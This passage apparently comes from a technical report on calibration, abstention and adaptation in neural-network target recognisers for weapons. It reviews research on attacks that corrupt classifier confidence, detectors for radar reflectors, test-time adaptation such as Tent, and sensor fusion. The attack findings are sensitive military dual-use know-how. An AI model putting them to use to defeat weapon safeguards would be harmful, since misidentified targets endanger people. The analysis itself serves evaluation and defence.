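SelectiveNet abstained far more often when capitals appeared, but hardly more often on the copied mistakes. The 76.8% error rate probably covers the copies alone, because SelectiveNet made almost no errors on ordinary lowercase letters, which were half of that test set. Only the repetition distinguishes the copies from ordinary letters, and a system that judges one image at a time can't detect it.

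### Ordinary adaptation and designed inputs

Opponents also adapt for reasons unrelated to neural networks. They buy new vehicles, change their routes and hide from human observers. These changes break different calibration assumptions than inputs designed to mislead a network do.

| Opponent's change | Effect on the images | Assumption that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Drives military trucks in civilian traffic | The mix of classes changes | Each class is as common as in the calibration set |
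| Fields a new or rebuilt vehicle | A new class or subtype appears | The calibration set represents every vehicle the weapon will meet |
| Moves at night, under trees or in convoy | Each class looks different, and successive images resemble each other | Images of each class look the same as before and are independent |
| Alters vehicles to mislead the network | Images cluster where the network is wrong | The images don't depend on the network's mistakes |

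A developer can partly correct for the first three changes by estimating the new class mix or collecting new images. Inputs that an opponent has designed are harder to correct for. Altering a tank doesn't change its class, so this is technically a covariate shift, but reweighting the calibration images doesn't help if none of them resemble the altered tank.

Conformal prediction also loses its guarantee, because an attacker can break exchangeability with changes too small to see (*Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions*, 2025). The prediction sets may then omit the true class or grow too large to be useful. A weapon that acts only on single-class sets could make a confident mistake if the set omits the true class, and would abstain if the set is too large.

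Inputs designed to fool a network don't have to be subtle. Goldwasser and colleagues mention spammers who get explicit images past filters by covering part of the picture with a large coloured rectangle. There is also no sharp line between designing such inputs and ordinary adaptation. An opponent who keeps whichever camouflage survives best may end up with a pattern that exploits a weapon's neural network without knowing the weapon has one.

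### Changing the confidence but not the answer

Most research on manipulated images concerns changes that make a network give wrong answers. In *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*, Galil and El-Yaniv (2021) left every answer unchanged and altered only the confidence, lowering it for right answers and raising it for wrong ones. In one example, a network labelled both a tank and a pair of binoculars "tank". It was more confident about the real tank at first, but tiny changes to the images made it more confident about the binoculars.

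The table gives the area under the risk-coverage curve for ImageNet photographs. This area is the average selective risk over all levels of coverage. A random ranking would give an area equal to the error rate. The attackers in these tests could see the network's answers but not its internal workings.

| Source of confidence | Accuracy | Area before | Area after | Random ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
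| One ResNet-50 | 76% | 0.07 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Ensemble of five ResNet-50s | 78% | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.22 |
| One VGG16 | 73% | 0.08 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| VGG16 with 30 dropout passes | 73% | 0.09 | 0.26 | 0.27 |

Confidence became a worse guide than chance in three of the four cases, and no better than chance for dropout. Larger ensembles were more resistant, but their confidence still became much less reliable. When the attackers had full access to another network, almost all of its most confident 20% of answers were wrong, although its overall accuracy was still 78%. SelectiveNet, trained on CIFAR-10, also failed. With one network design, its error rate on the images it answered rose from 0.1% to 8%.

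An operator who monitored only accuracy would not notice Galil and El-Yaniv's attack. Temperature scaling wouldn't help much, because it hardly changes how predictions rank by confidence. The main obstacle for the attacker is that the method requires the true class of each image, or a good guess at it, but an opponent altering its own vehicles knows what they are. The difficulty of carrying out the attack physically is probably a stronger protection, because Galil and El-Yaniv changed pixels directly, and an opponent who can only change the vehicle has much less control over the image.

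In *Evaluating Robustness of Predictive Uncertainty Estimation* (2020), Kopetzki, Charpentier and colleagues tested four models that output a Dirichlet distribution, including the evidential network with the 2018 loss. They altered CIFAR-10 images to cause wrong answers and checked whether the models' uncertainty revealed the alteration. None of the four models detected it reliably, and the evidential network scored between 42 and 49 for every size of alteration, on a scale where 50 is chance.

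They then attacked the uncertainty estimate itself. The evidential network's score for separating familiar CIFAR-10 images from unfamiliar photographs of house numbers fell from 80 to 22 when they altered the CIFAR-10 images, and to 35 when they altered the house-number photographs by the same amount. In a weapon, the first kind of alteration would make the system abstain on a real tank, and the second could lead it to act on a type of object that was absent from its training data.

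Training on manipulated images tended to make verdicts more reliable for either familiar or unfamiliar images, but less reliable for the other kind. For one evidential network trained this way, Kopetzki and colleagues could prove that small changes would not alter the correct verdict of "familiar" or "unfamiliar" for 84% of familiar images but only 8% of unfamiliar ones. When they used more random noise in the test procedure, the figures were 2% and 100%.

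### Evaluations from 2025 and 2026

Attacks designed only to change a model's answer have mixed effects on its uncertainty. *Uncertainty Quantification In Surface Landmines and UXO Classification Using MC Dropout* (2025) gives examples of altered images that fooled a classifier of landmines and unexploded ordnance but sharply raised its uncertainty. *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP* (2025) reports that attacks on CLIP, a model that matches images with text, lowered both accuracy and uncertainty on most of the 16 datasets, so the model made confident mistakes.

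In *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models*, Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025) attacked the uncertainty estimates of a Bayesian neural network that read handwritten digits. The network was normally much less certain when shown letters, but small changes to the images nearly erased this difference. Raising the uncertainty on digits was easier than lowering it on letters, which suggests that an opponent could make a weapon abstain more easily than make it act on an unfamiliar object. The network had only two hidden layers of ten units, so this may not hold for a modern target recogniser. In a separate test on wine quality, attackers who had the training data but didn't know the network's design did almost as well as those who knew everything, so keeping the design secret may offer little protection.

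In *Robustness Meets Uncertainty*, Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt (2026) compared seven ways of training networks to withstand manipulation. They scored each network by the share of all images that it answers incorrectly, averaged over every level of coverage. If r is the error rate without abstention, a perfect ranking scores r²/2 and a random one r/2. The table applies these formulas to TRADES-AWP, one of the stronger existing methods, with all scores in percent.

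| CIFAR-10 images | Accuracy | Measured score | Perfect ranking | Random ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 84.6 | 3.9 | 1.2 | 7.7 |
| Naturally distorted | 78.0 | 6.3 | 2.4 | 11.0 |
| Manipulated | 52.4 | 13.0 | 11.3 | 23.8 |

Sournac and colleagues conclude that uncertainty no longer separates right from wrong answers under attack. Their scores don't really support this, because the score on manipulated images is close to that of a perfect ranking. Most of the deterioration in the score comes from the network giving more wrong answers. The network still made some very confident mistakes, since it could answer only 26% of manipulated images with an error rate of 5%, while a perfect ranking would have allowed about 55%.

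The ranking may have held up because the attackers in the main tests tried only to change the model's answer. Galil and El-Yaniv point out that a model can have low confidence in an image pushed just across the boundary between two classes. An attacker who also targeted the confidence would probably do more damage.

Methods that improved accuracy under attack did not always improve abstention. On average across clean and manipulated images, one recent training method had higher accuracy than standard training on manipulated images (69.9% against 68.1%) but a worse abstention score (8.00 against 7.85). Sournac and colleagues' own method limits how far a manipulation can move the Dirichlet parameters of an evidential network. It did better on both measures, with 71.8% accuracy and an abstention score of 6.52.

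### A detector for manipulated radar images

*Adversarial Phenomenon in the Eyes of Bayesian Deep Learning* (Rawat, Wistuba and Nicolae, 2017) found that Bayesian networks were uncertain about manipulated images and suggested using this uncertainty to detect them. *Uncertainty-Aware SAR ATR* (Ye, Kannan and colleagues, 2024), a study involving the US Army Research Laboratory, applied the idea to radar images of the ten military vehicles in MSTAR.

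The researchers manipulated radar images to imitate small reflectors attached to a vehicle. They consider this more realistic than changing individual pixels, which would require breaking into the radar system. Adding three reflectors reduced the accuracy of three classifiers from at least 97% to between 8% and 17%.

The detector classifies each image many times with weights drawn from a Bayesian network, then measures disagreement between the results by their mutual information, as ensembles do. It warns the operator if the mutual information exceeds a threshold. Across three network designs and three numbers of reflectors, it caught 81% to 92% of manipulated images when it also flagged 20% of ordinary ones, and 66% to 86% when false alarms were limited to 10%. A second tool highlights suspicious pixels for the operator. With 50 pixels highlighted, it found 55% to 91% of the reflectors.

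The false alarms matter more if manipulation is rare. Suppose five of 100 vehicles carry reflectors, and the detector flags 80% of manipulated vehicles and 20% of ordinary ones. It flags four manipulated vehicles, misses the fifth, and wrongly flags 19 ordinary ones. A weapon that abstained on every alarm would lose a fifth of its engagements with ordinary vehicles.

Ye and colleagues set the threshold using 50 ordinary images and 50 images with the same kind of manipulation as the test images. They did not test an opponent who knew about the detector and designed reflectors to keep the uncertainty low. Their result therefore shows that manipulations designed only to change the network's answer often change its uncertainty detectably too. The detection rate could be lower than 81% against an opponent trying to avoid detection.

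The rate is likely to be lower against such an opponent. In *Attacking Bayes*, Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024) found that fairly simple attacks could defeat Bayesian networks, even when the networks' uncertainty was used to detect manipulation. They also identified conceptual and experimental errors in earlier claims that these networks are inherently robust. An opponent has less freedom with reflectors than with pixels, so the drop for radar might be smaller, but only a test could establish that.

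Detection also does little against an opponent who only wants a tank to survive. If the reflectors trigger an alarm and the weapon abstains, the tank is safe unless the operator intervenes. The detector is more useful for preventing attacks on the wrong object.

### What abstaining can guarantee

Goldwasser and colleagues prove that a classifier can limit its errors on any test inputs, even if an opponent with full knowledge of the classifier picks them. To do so, it must be able to abstain, and it must see the unlabelled test inputs before deciding where to abstain. Their algorithm, for two classes, works like this:

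1. Train a classifier h on labelled images.
2. Collect the unlabelled test images, including any the opponent has chosen.
3. Search the same family of classifiers for one that agrees with h on every training image but disagrees with it on many test images.
4. Abstain wherever the two disagree.
5. Repeat until no such classifier disagrees with h on more than a share ε of the test images, counting only those the system still answers.

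The proof assumes that the true labelling rule is in the family, so h can classify every training image correctly. If h were still wrong on more than a share ε of the test images, the true rule would be the kind of classifier sought in step 3, and the search would have continued. Copying a mistake thousands of times also fails, because the copies add up to a large disagreement.

With n training images and n test images, the guarantee holds with probability at least 1 − δ for

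ε = √((2d/n) × log₂(2n)) + (1/n) × log₂(1/δ)

Here d is the VC dimension, which measures how flexible the family of classifiers is. The system misclassifies at most a fraction ε of the test images and abstains on at most a fraction ε of new images from the training conditions. For d = 10 and δ = 0.01, ε is 17% with 10,000 images of each kind, 5.9% with 100,000 and 2.0% with a million.

A linear rule using nine measurements has a VC dimension of 10. A modern neural network has millions of weights and usually a VC dimension at least as large, so with any realistic number of images the formula gives a limit above 100%, which guarantees nothing. Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that some families need about d/ε² images, up to a constant factor, so a better algorithm can't always get by with fewer.

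The other conditions would also be difficult to meet in the field:

- **The same image must always have the same correct label.** A decoy that looks exactly like a tank to the sensor violates this condition.
- **The family must contain the true rule.** If even the best classifier in the family is wrong 2% of the time, no algorithm can guarantee keeping both errors in the new conditions and abstentions in the old ones below 5%.
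- **The system needs a large batch of images from the new conditions.** A unit could collect them over several days, but a weapon facing its first altered vehicle has only one. If the opponent changes its behaviour again, the unit needs a new batch.

Even when the conditions hold, the guarantee allows the weapon to abstain on nearly every image that differs from its training images. The error limit also applies to wrong answers as a share of all images, so it doesn't directly limit selective risk. If ε is 5% and the weapon answers on only 10% of images, up to half of its answers could be wrong.

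In the letter experiment, a simpler version of the method trained a second classifier to distinguish training letters from test letters, and the system abstained on those that clearly came from the test set. With a suitable threshold, it made few errors on either altered test set and seldom abstained on ordinary letters.

*Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) extends the approach to systems that learn a sequence of actions from an expert. At each step, the system compares its planned action with those of several other policies that also fit the training demonstrations, and it stops at the first disagreement. It needs recordings of the expert in the new environment, but the recordings don't have to include the expert's actions. For a weapon, that would mean footage of skilled operators already dealing with the opponent's new behaviour.

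## Models that adapt during deployment

A unit that moves from desert to snow can collect thousands of images of its new surroundings within days, but labelling them takes people and time. Test-time adaptation is meant to avoid that work by having software on the weapon continually adjust the deployed network, using only the incoming unlabelled images.

### New statistics for new conditions

The simplest form changes only the network's batch-normalisation layers. Such a layer puts each channel of the features, roughly the responses to one visual pattern, on a standard scale:

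x̂ = (x − μ) / √(σ² + ε)

Here μ and σ² are the channel's mean and variance, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Developers normally fix μ and σ² after training. Suppose a channel has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2 in clear air, and fog lowers these to 6 and 1. A response of 7 is high for a foggy image, but the layer normalizes it to −1.5, so the next layer receives an unusually low value.

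Nado, Padhy and colleagues (2020) recalculate μ and σ² from the batch of images the network is about to classify (*Evaluating Prediction-Time Batch Normalization for Robustness under Covariate Shift*). The response of 7 then becomes +1. The recalculation improved accuracy and calibration on distorted photographs, and batches of 100 images gave most of the benefit. Freezing the statistics from the first batch of each distortion and reusing them for later batches worked almost as well.

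Recomputing the batch normalization statistics helped less on images without artificial distortion. On a newly collected set of ImageNet photographs, it lowered a ResNet-50's ECE from 0.085 to 0.065, but accuracy fell from 62.0% to 58.3%. It also made a network pretrained on 300 million other images perform worse on distorted photographs. Nado and colleagues suspect that this network's original statistics already reflected many kinds of distortion.

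### Tent

Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *Tent*, add a second step. After normalising a channel, the layer multiplies it by a scale γ and adds a shift β. These numbers make up less than 1% of the network's parameters. For each batch, Tent works like this:

1. Recalculate the mean and variance of every channel.
2. Classify the images and output the answers.
3. Calculate the average entropy of the predictions.
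4. Change every γ and β slightly in the direction that lowers the entropy.
5. Use the new values for the next batch.

Tent relies on the fact that low-entropy predictions are more often right, even on distorted images. On the strongest distortions of CIFAR-10, the average error rate was 40.8% without adaptation, 17.3% with updated normalization statistics alone and 14.3% with Tent. But when a network trained on handwritten digits was tested on house numbers, Tent raised its error rate from 71.3% to 79.8%.

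The threat to calibration comes from step 4. With two classes, let z be the logit of "military" minus the logit of "civilian", and p the probability of "military". Using natural logarithms, the push on z that lowers the entropy H is

−dH/dz = z × p × (1 − p)

The push has the same sign as z, so it moves a p of 0.6 towards 1 and a p of 0.4 towards 0. The formula does not include the true class. If 100 vehicles each have a well-calibrated p of 0.6, 60 of them are military. Raising p to 0.9 for all 100 still leaves 60 right answers, so the network becomes overconfident by 0.30.

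All images share the same γ and β, so an update driven by other images can also lower a vehicle's predicted probability from 0.6 to below 0.5, and later updates push it towards 0. This may make the prediction right or wrong.

### Accuracy and confidence after adaptation

Kim, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *MIRA*, measured the effect for a ResNet-34 on distorted ImageNet photographs:

| Adaptation | Accuracy | Average confidence | ECE |
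|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.184 | 0.374 | 0.190 |
| Tent | 0.342 | 0.405 | 0.064 |
| Tent with the entropy loss doubled | 0.366 | 0.439 | 0.073 |

Tent improved calibration here because it raised accuracy much more than confidence. Doubling the loss raised accuracy by another 0.024 but confidence by 0.034, which made calibration worse.

*Uncertainty-Calibrated Test-Time Model Adaptation without Forgetting* (2024) makes it possible to separate the two steps. Its experiments used a ResNet-50 and the strongest distortions of ImageNet. Each table cell gives accuracy, then expected calibration error (ECE).

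| Method | Average of 15 distortions | Fog | Low contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 0.179, 0.126 | 0.219, 0.167 | 0.053, 0.067 |
| New statistics only | 0.337, 0.027 | 0.505, 0.054 | 0.181, 0.076 |
| Tent | 0.431, 0.085 | 0.577, 0.034 | 0.300, 0.219 |
| CoTTA | 0.388, 0.293 | 0.477, 0.325 | 0.360, 0.360 |
| EATA | 0.484, 0.143 | 0.595, 0.116 | 0.452, 0.186 |
| EATA-C | 0.495, 0.057 | 0.604, 0.032 | 0.490, 0.060 |

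On average, the new statistics account for the whole improvement in calibration, and Tent's entropy step then reverses part of it while raising accuracy. The result depends on the distortion. In fog, Tent had a lower ECE than new statistics alone, but at low contrast its ECE was three times that of the unadapted network.

This also helps to explain a finding that seems to contradict the first table. Nam, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reliable Test-Time Adaptation*, found that calibration error tripled while Tent adapted to a single kind of noise on CIFAR-10. Their baseline was the start of the run, when the network probably already benefited from new statistics. Tent also does not always cause overconfidence. In simulated fog, Kim and colleagues found that an EfficientNet-B0 stayed underconfident throughout adaptation, while a ResNet-34 stayed overconfident.

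The last three methods in the table are designed to make adaptation more stable. CoTTA learns from predictions averaged over altered copies of each image and restores some randomly chosen weights to their original values at each step. EATA skips images whose predictions have high entropy or resemble recent ones, and it penalises changes to important weights. EATA can still learn from confident mistakes, however, because their entropy is low.

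EATA-C compares the full network's answer with that of a version that randomly omits some layers. It lowers the entropy if the two agree and raises it if they disagree. *Rethinking the Test-Time Prompt Tuning Objective from the Perspective of Calibration* (2026) also recommends preserving uncertainty on ambiguous images, for vision-language models that adapt by changing their text prompt.

MIRA adds random noise to the last layer and gives less weight to images whose predictions change with the noise. On a ResNet-50, adding MIRA to Tent raised accuracy from 36.6% to 39.5% and lowered the ECE from 0.048 to 0.036. The improvement was less useful for CLIP on distorted CIFAR-10 images, where the ECE was still 0.336 after falling from 0.363. MIRA also needed 3.7 times the memory of an unadapted ResNet-34, while Tent needed 2.2 times, so MIRA could be impractical on a small platform.

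Some methods avoid minimising entropy. *Contrastive Test-Time Adaptation* (2022) reports an ECE of 0.007 for its method and 0.030 for an entropy-based one on a benchmark that shifts from computer renderings to photographs. Developers who train recognisers on synthetic images face a similar shift.

### Long runs, single images and convoys

Tent adapts a network by minimizing the entropy of its predictions. Entropy is zero, the best possible result, if the network labels every image "tank" with confidence 1. *COME* (2024) describes how Tent can lead to this kind of failure. Uncertainty drops quickly, accuracy rises briefly and then falls, and the network eventually assigns nearly all the probability to one class.

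How soon accuracy collapses varies. On ImageNet, Tent's accuracy fell to almost zero after three distortions (about 2,300 batches of 64 images) without resets. *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* (Guha Majumdar and Saha, 2026) reports no collapse on CIFAR-10, but its run lasted only 256 batches and had ten classes instead of 1,000.

Tent raised accuracy by an average of 13 percentage points across 75 combinations of distortion and severity, each tested separately, but by only 5 points in simulated weather. Tent and two similar methods each lowered accuracy in six or seven combinations, mainly mild ones such as light fog, where the original network was already right at least 90% of the time.

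The decline can also be gradual. *Uncertainty-Calibrated Test-Time Model Adaptation without Forgetting* tested a network that labels every pixel of a road scene, running it through fog, night, rain and snow ten times without a reset. The scores are the percentage overlap between predicted and true regions.

| Method | Night, first round | Night, tenth round | Snow, first round | Snow, tenth round |
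|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 40.3 | 40.3 | 57.8 | 57.8 |
| New statistics only | 38.0 | 38.0 | 53.0 | 53.0 |
| Tent | 40.2 | 30.4 | 57.3 | 48.7 |
| EATA-C | 44.3 | 48.7 | 61.1 | 64.1 |

Using new statistics, which worked well on distorted photographs, made this network worse from the start. The road test did not measure calibration, so it can't show whether Tent's confidence fell along with its accuracy.

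A weapon may also receive images of only one vehicle at a time. When Tent adapted a ResNet-50 to noisy ImageNet photographs one at a time, the model's accuracy fell from 2.2% to 0.1%. Using the 32 most recent images instead raised it to 28.1%. However, a weapon's 32 most recent images could all show the same vehicle.

A drone following a convoy may see only one type of vehicle for hours, which skews the normalization statistics it recomputes from incoming images. Suppose a channel outputs 12 for tanks and 8 for trucks. With equal numbers of each, the mean is 10 and the standard deviation is 2, so normalization maps tanks to +1 and trucks to −1. If the drone sees only tanks, the mean rises to 12 and tanks map to 0, halfway between the two classes. The channel no longer provides evidence that these are tanks, and Tent then makes the network more certain of whatever it predicts.

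The experiments above mostly used streams that mix many classes, so they give little evidence of how often this would happen. EATA skips similar predictions, which would keep much of a convoy out of the entropy step, but the convoy would still determine the statistics. Guha Majumdar and Saha mention another method, designed for small or one-sided batches, that restores the network when the loss collapses, but they did not test it.

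### The threshold and the tested model

A designer who sets an abstention threshold on the frozen network knows how often answers above it were wrong in testing. Adaptation changes which answers pass. Here is an invented example with 100 foggy vehicles and a threshold of 0.9:

| Network | Right answers | Answers above the threshold | Wrong answers above the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 65 | 40 | 4 |
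| Adapted | 75 | 75 | 12 |

The adapted network is more accurate, but the weapon makes three times as many mistakes, and selective risk has risen from 10% to 16%. Anyone who measured only accuracy would consider the update a success.

A network that adapts during deployment is no longer the one that testers approved. Two weapons that leave the factory with the same software will differ after a week on different roads. Even if only the normalization statistics change, the network's confidence about one vehicle depends on which other vehicles were in the batch. Investigators trying to reproduce a mistake would need the weights and the batch from that moment, as well as the image. An opponent who knew that a weapon adapts could try to influence it by driving chosen vehicles past its camera. Rules on retesting changed weapons would have to specify when adaptation requires a new test.

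### Limiting what adaptation can do

Resetting the network to its tested weights prevents errors from building up. Tent's figures in the ImageNet table depend on resets before each new distortion. The researchers knew when the distortion changed, but a weapon would have to detect the change. Each reset also discards what the network has gained by adapting. CoTTA's partial resets kept its road-scene scores almost constant for ten rounds. On ImageNet, however, its ECE was 0.036 on the first distortion and 0.359 on the last, so a method can avoid collapse and still become badly overconfident.

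Adapting only the statistics puts a tighter limit on how much the network can change. A unit could calculate them from one batch, freeze them, and test the network before the weapon uses it. The road scenes show why that test is necessary. *Hidden Trajectories Don't Lie* (2026) offers another way to keep the network fixed. Developers train a repair module on known distortions and freeze it before deployment, so testers could examine the module and the network together.

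A third safeguard is to accept an update only if tests show that it helps. *SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) does this for language models that choose from a list of options, such as possible topics for a news item. When labelled examples from new conditions arrive, the system trains an updated model and compares it with the current one on 80 further examples. It keeps the update only if a sign test gives p < 0.10 and accuracy on earlier tasks falls by no more than 5 percentage points.

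The sign test counts only the examples on which one model is right and the other wrong. If an update corrects 12 answers and makes 6 others wrong, accuracy rises by 7.5 points, but p is 0.12 and the gate rejects the update. With a small language model, the gate accepted all the useful updates and rejected a control update for which nothing had changed. With a larger model, it rejected an update that raised accuracy by 2.5 to 7.5 points in all three runs, and final accuracy was 0.4 to 1.4 points below that of methods that always update. For a weapon, rejecting some useful updates is probably acceptable.

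The system also compares the mix of classes in its recent predictions with the usual mix. This check detected 95% to 99% of streams in which the class mix had changed completely, while detectors based on confidence or on the inputs caught at most 1%. A similar check could pause a drone's adaptation when a convoy fills its view.

The gate needs labels, which test-time adaptation was supposed to avoid. *Beyond Model Adaptation at Test Time* (2024) describes AETTA, which estimates an adapted network's accuracy from disagreement between dropout passes. This estimate could in principle replace the labels, but dropout passes can all give the same wrong answer.

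The remaining option is to recalibrate after each update. A temperature fitted on the original validation images isn't enough. When Nam and colleagues applied such a temperature to a ResNet-50 that Tent was adapting on CIFAR-100, the ECE was 0.096 when the distortion stayed the same but 0.517 when it kept changing. With their method, SICL, it was 0.075 and 0.066 respectively. SICL makes 20 copies of each image's early features and randomly changes their average level and contrast. Its confidence is the share of copies that still give the original answer, lowered if the answer also stays the same after changes that should destroy the image's content. SICL needs no labels, but it replaces the confidence score, so the designer would have to set the abstention threshold again.

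After adaptation, Saeed and colleagues use 160 labelled examples per task to recalculate the threshold for answering, aiming for errors in at most 10% of answers. The small model then answered 44.5% of one set of customer requests with a 4.5% error rate, but its error rate on its original tasks was 11.6%, above the target. On financial news, it answered only about five of 400 questions and got two wrong.

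More labels would make the threshold more dependable, but the number needed grows quickly as the permitted error rate falls. To certify one fixed threshold with 90% confidence using this method, a unit needs at least 22 labelled answers above the threshold, all correct, for an error limit of 10%. It needs at least 45 for a limit of 5% and 230 for a limit of 1%, and it would need a new set after every update.

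## Combining sensors whose confidence is wrong

A designer can add a second sensor that fog or darkness affects less, instead of adapting one network to those conditions. A thermal camera works at night, and radar works through cloud. Software combines, or fuses, the sensors' outputs, and the weapon compares the fused confidence with its abstention threshold. Fusion often improves accuracy, but it can also turn moderate overconfidence from each sensor into near-certainty.

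### Two sensors that agree

Chen, Shi and colleagues (2021), in *Multimodal Object Detection via Probabilistic Ensembling*, derive a fusion rule for visible-light and thermal cameras from Bayes' rule:

p(k | x₁, x₂) ∝ p(k | x₁) × p(k | x₂) / p(k)

Here x₁ and x₂ are the two images and p(k) is the frequency of class k. The rule assumes that, for vehicles of the same class, the two sensors' images vary independently. With two equally common classes, the odds multiply. If both sensors report 0.9 for "tank", each gives odds of 9 to 1, and the fused odds are 81 to 1, a confidence of 0.988. A weapon with a threshold of 0.95 would act on this fused confidence but not on either sensor's alone.

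Now suppose that in fog both sensors still report 0.9 but are right only 70% of the time. The true odds are 7 to 3 for each. If their errors are independent, the fused odds should be 49 to 9, a confidence of 0.845. If they fail on the same vehicles, the second sensor adds nothing and the fused confidence should be 0.7. For 100 foggy vehicles:

| Errors | Vehicles on which the sensors agree | Wrong answers among these | Fused confidence | Accuracy |
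|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 58 | 9 | 0.988 | 0.845 |
| Always shared | 100 | 30 | 0.988 | 0.70 |

When the sensors disagree, their odds cancel, leaving a probability of 0.5, and the weapon abstains. This protects 42 of the 100 vehicles if the errors are independent and none if they are shared. Calibrating each sensor separately doesn't solve the problem, because two sensors that correctly report 0.7 still combine to 0.845 when their errors are shared.

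Omitting the division by p(k) also makes the fused confidence wrong. In the earlier prior-shift example, the correct confidence for each sensor was 0.5 on a road where one vehicle in ten is military. Fusing two such sensors with independent errors should give 0.9, but software that multiplies their probabilities without dividing by the new class frequencies gives 0.5.

On a pedestrian dataset, Chen and colleagues' visible-light detector had an average miss rate of 15% by day and 27% at night, while their thermal detector had 25% by day and 8% at night. Multiplying the two detectors' scores reduced the overall miss rate to 8.5%, whereas averaging them gave 19.4%. Multiplying helped even when the detectors' errors were not independent, but Chen and colleagues found it crucial to calibrate the scores first, particularly when the detectors came from different developers. However, the miss rate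 depends on how detections rank, so it can fall even if every fused score is too high.

### Many frames from one camera

The same multiplication can combine successive frames. If the network gives "tank" a probability of 0.7 in each of five frames, the fused confidence is 0.986. A camera running at 30 frames per second takes five frames in a sixth of a second. If the vehicle and the fog have hardly changed in that time, the five frames contain little more information than one.

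Robots that build labelled 3D maps have this problem. In *On the Overconfidence Problem in Semantic 3D Mapping*, Marques, Zhai and colleagues (2023) describe a network that assigns a class a probability of 0.51 in each of 50 nearby views. Combining these predictions by multiplication raises the probability to 0.88. They fitted a temperature on 21 indoor scenes and tested it on 100 others. The table reports a version of ECE that weights every class equally.

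| Network and correction | Error on single images | Error on the fused map |
|---|---|---|
| Segformer, none | 0.124 | 0.451 |
| Segformer, temperature fitted on images | 0.114 | 0.450 |
| Segformer, temperature fitted on the map | 0.546 | 0.176 |
| ESANet, none | 0.187 | 0.292 |
| ESANet, temperature fitted on images | 0.159 | 0.294 |
| ESANet, temperature fitted on the map | 0.656 | 0.177 |

Better calibration on single images had almost no effect on the map. The temperature that worked for the map made calibration on single images much worse, because it has to offset the repeated counting across frames. The right temperature probably also depends on how many frames show each object, so one fitted on vehicles seen in many frames could be wrong for a vehicle seen in only a few.

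Multiplying probabilities across frames is also sensitive to outliers. If five frames give "truck" 0.7 and a sixth gives "tank" 0.999, the fused answer is "tank" with confidence 0.94. *Robust Fusion for Bayesian Semantic Mapping* (2023) reduces this effect by softening each frame's probabilities and accounting for the network's epistemic uncertainty.

Marques and colleagues also discuss the geometric mean, which keeps any number of identical frames at 0.7, but it doesn't raise the confidence when a new view agrees either. *FOCUS* (2026), a method for robots that check whether objects have changed, uses a compromise in which n frames from one direction count as √n frames. The 50 views at 0.51 then give 0.57 instead of 0.88. However, 25 frames at 0.7 still count as five and give 0.986, so enough frames from one direction still bring the result close to certainty.

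Plain multiplication remains common. The survey *Semantic Visual Simultaneous Localization and Mapping* (2025) describes this kind of Bayesian updating as the dominant approach for detailed labelled maps, and *Multi-Object Tracking Consistently Improves Wildlife Inference* (2026) uses it to identify animals across video frames.

### Two position estimates

A weapon also has to track where a vehicle is, partly so that it assigns each classification to the right one. A Kalman filter, the standard tracking method, weights estimates by the inverse of their stated variances. For two estimates x̂₁ and x̂₂ with variances P₁ and P₂ and independent errors,

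1/P = 1/P₁ + 1/P₂

x̂ = P × (x̂₁/P₁ + x̂₂/P₂)

If two sensors each report a variance of 1 square metre, the fused position is the average of their estimates, with a stated variance of 0.5. But if the second sensor's true variance is 9, the true variance of the average is (1 + 9)/4 = 2.5, which is five times the stated figure and worse than using the first sensor alone. The correct weights would have given a variance of 0.9.

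Suppose the software looks for the vehicle within three standard deviations of the fused position, which is 2.1 metres at the stated variance. If the errors are normally distributed, the vehicle should be outside that distance 0.3% of the time according to the stated variance, but it will actually be outside about 18% of the time. When it is outside, the tracker may lose the vehicle or attach its label to a neighbour.

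Engineers call an estimate consistent if its average squared error is no larger than its stated variance. *Covariance Intersection-based Invariant Kalman Filtering(DInCIKF) for Distributed Pose Estimation* (2024) gives the conditions under which Kalman fusion preserves this property: the inputs must be consistent themselves and their errors uncorrelated. Two tests can reveal a violation:

- **With known positions,** for instance from a satellite receiver on a test vehicle, testers divide each squared error by the stated variance. The average should be about 1 per dimension. Here it would be 2.5/0.5 = 5.
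- **Without known positions,** they divide the squared difference between the two sensors by the sum of their stated variances. Here the average would again be 5, from (1 + 9)/(1 + 1). For a correct pair of sensors, the average of 20 independent comparisons falls between about 0.5 and 1.7 in 95% of cases.

A weapon could run the test in the field without known positions, but the test misses errors that both sensors share. Suppose each sensor has its own error with variance 1, and an error in the drone's own position adds a shared error with variance 8. The shared error cancels in the difference, so the test gives 1, the same value it would give if the stated variances were correct. The fused position has a variance of 8.5, 17 times the stated 0.5.

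### Covariance intersection

When nobody knows how strongly the errors are correlated, a tracker can use covariance intersection:

1/P = ω/P₁ + (1 − ω)/P₂

x̂ = P × (ω x̂₁/P₁ + (1 − ω) x̂₂/P₂)

The weight ω lies between 0 and 1. For positions in several dimensions, P₁ and P₂ become covariance matrices and the divisions become matrix inverses. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* suggests choosing ω to minimise the total variance or the volume of the uncertainty region. The result is consistent for any correlation between the errors.

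The method loses precision. *Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics* (2026) gives the example of two estimates with variance 1, for which the fused variance is also 1, whatever the weight. If the errors were independent, the true variance at equal weights would be 0.5. *State Estimation* (2026) attributes this overestimate to the method treating all the data as completely correlated.

Covariance intersection can still help when sensors have different strengths. Suppose a camera has variance 1 across the line of sight and 9 along it, and a radar has the reverse. With equal weights, covariance intersection gives a variance of 1.8 in both directions, while fusion that assumes independence gives 0.9.

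*Collaborative Bearing Estimation Using Set Membership Methods* (2023) explains that covariance intersection's guarantee holds only if each input's stated variance is at least as large as its true variance. The method therefore protects against unknown correlation but not against an overconfident sensor. In the example where one true variance is 9 instead of 1, covariance intersection with equal weights gives a variance of 1 when the true value is 2.5. The geometric mean of class probabilities has the same limit. If two sensors both give a probability of 0.9, the combined probability is also 0.9, which is too high if they are right 70% of the time.

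### Dempster–Shafer combination

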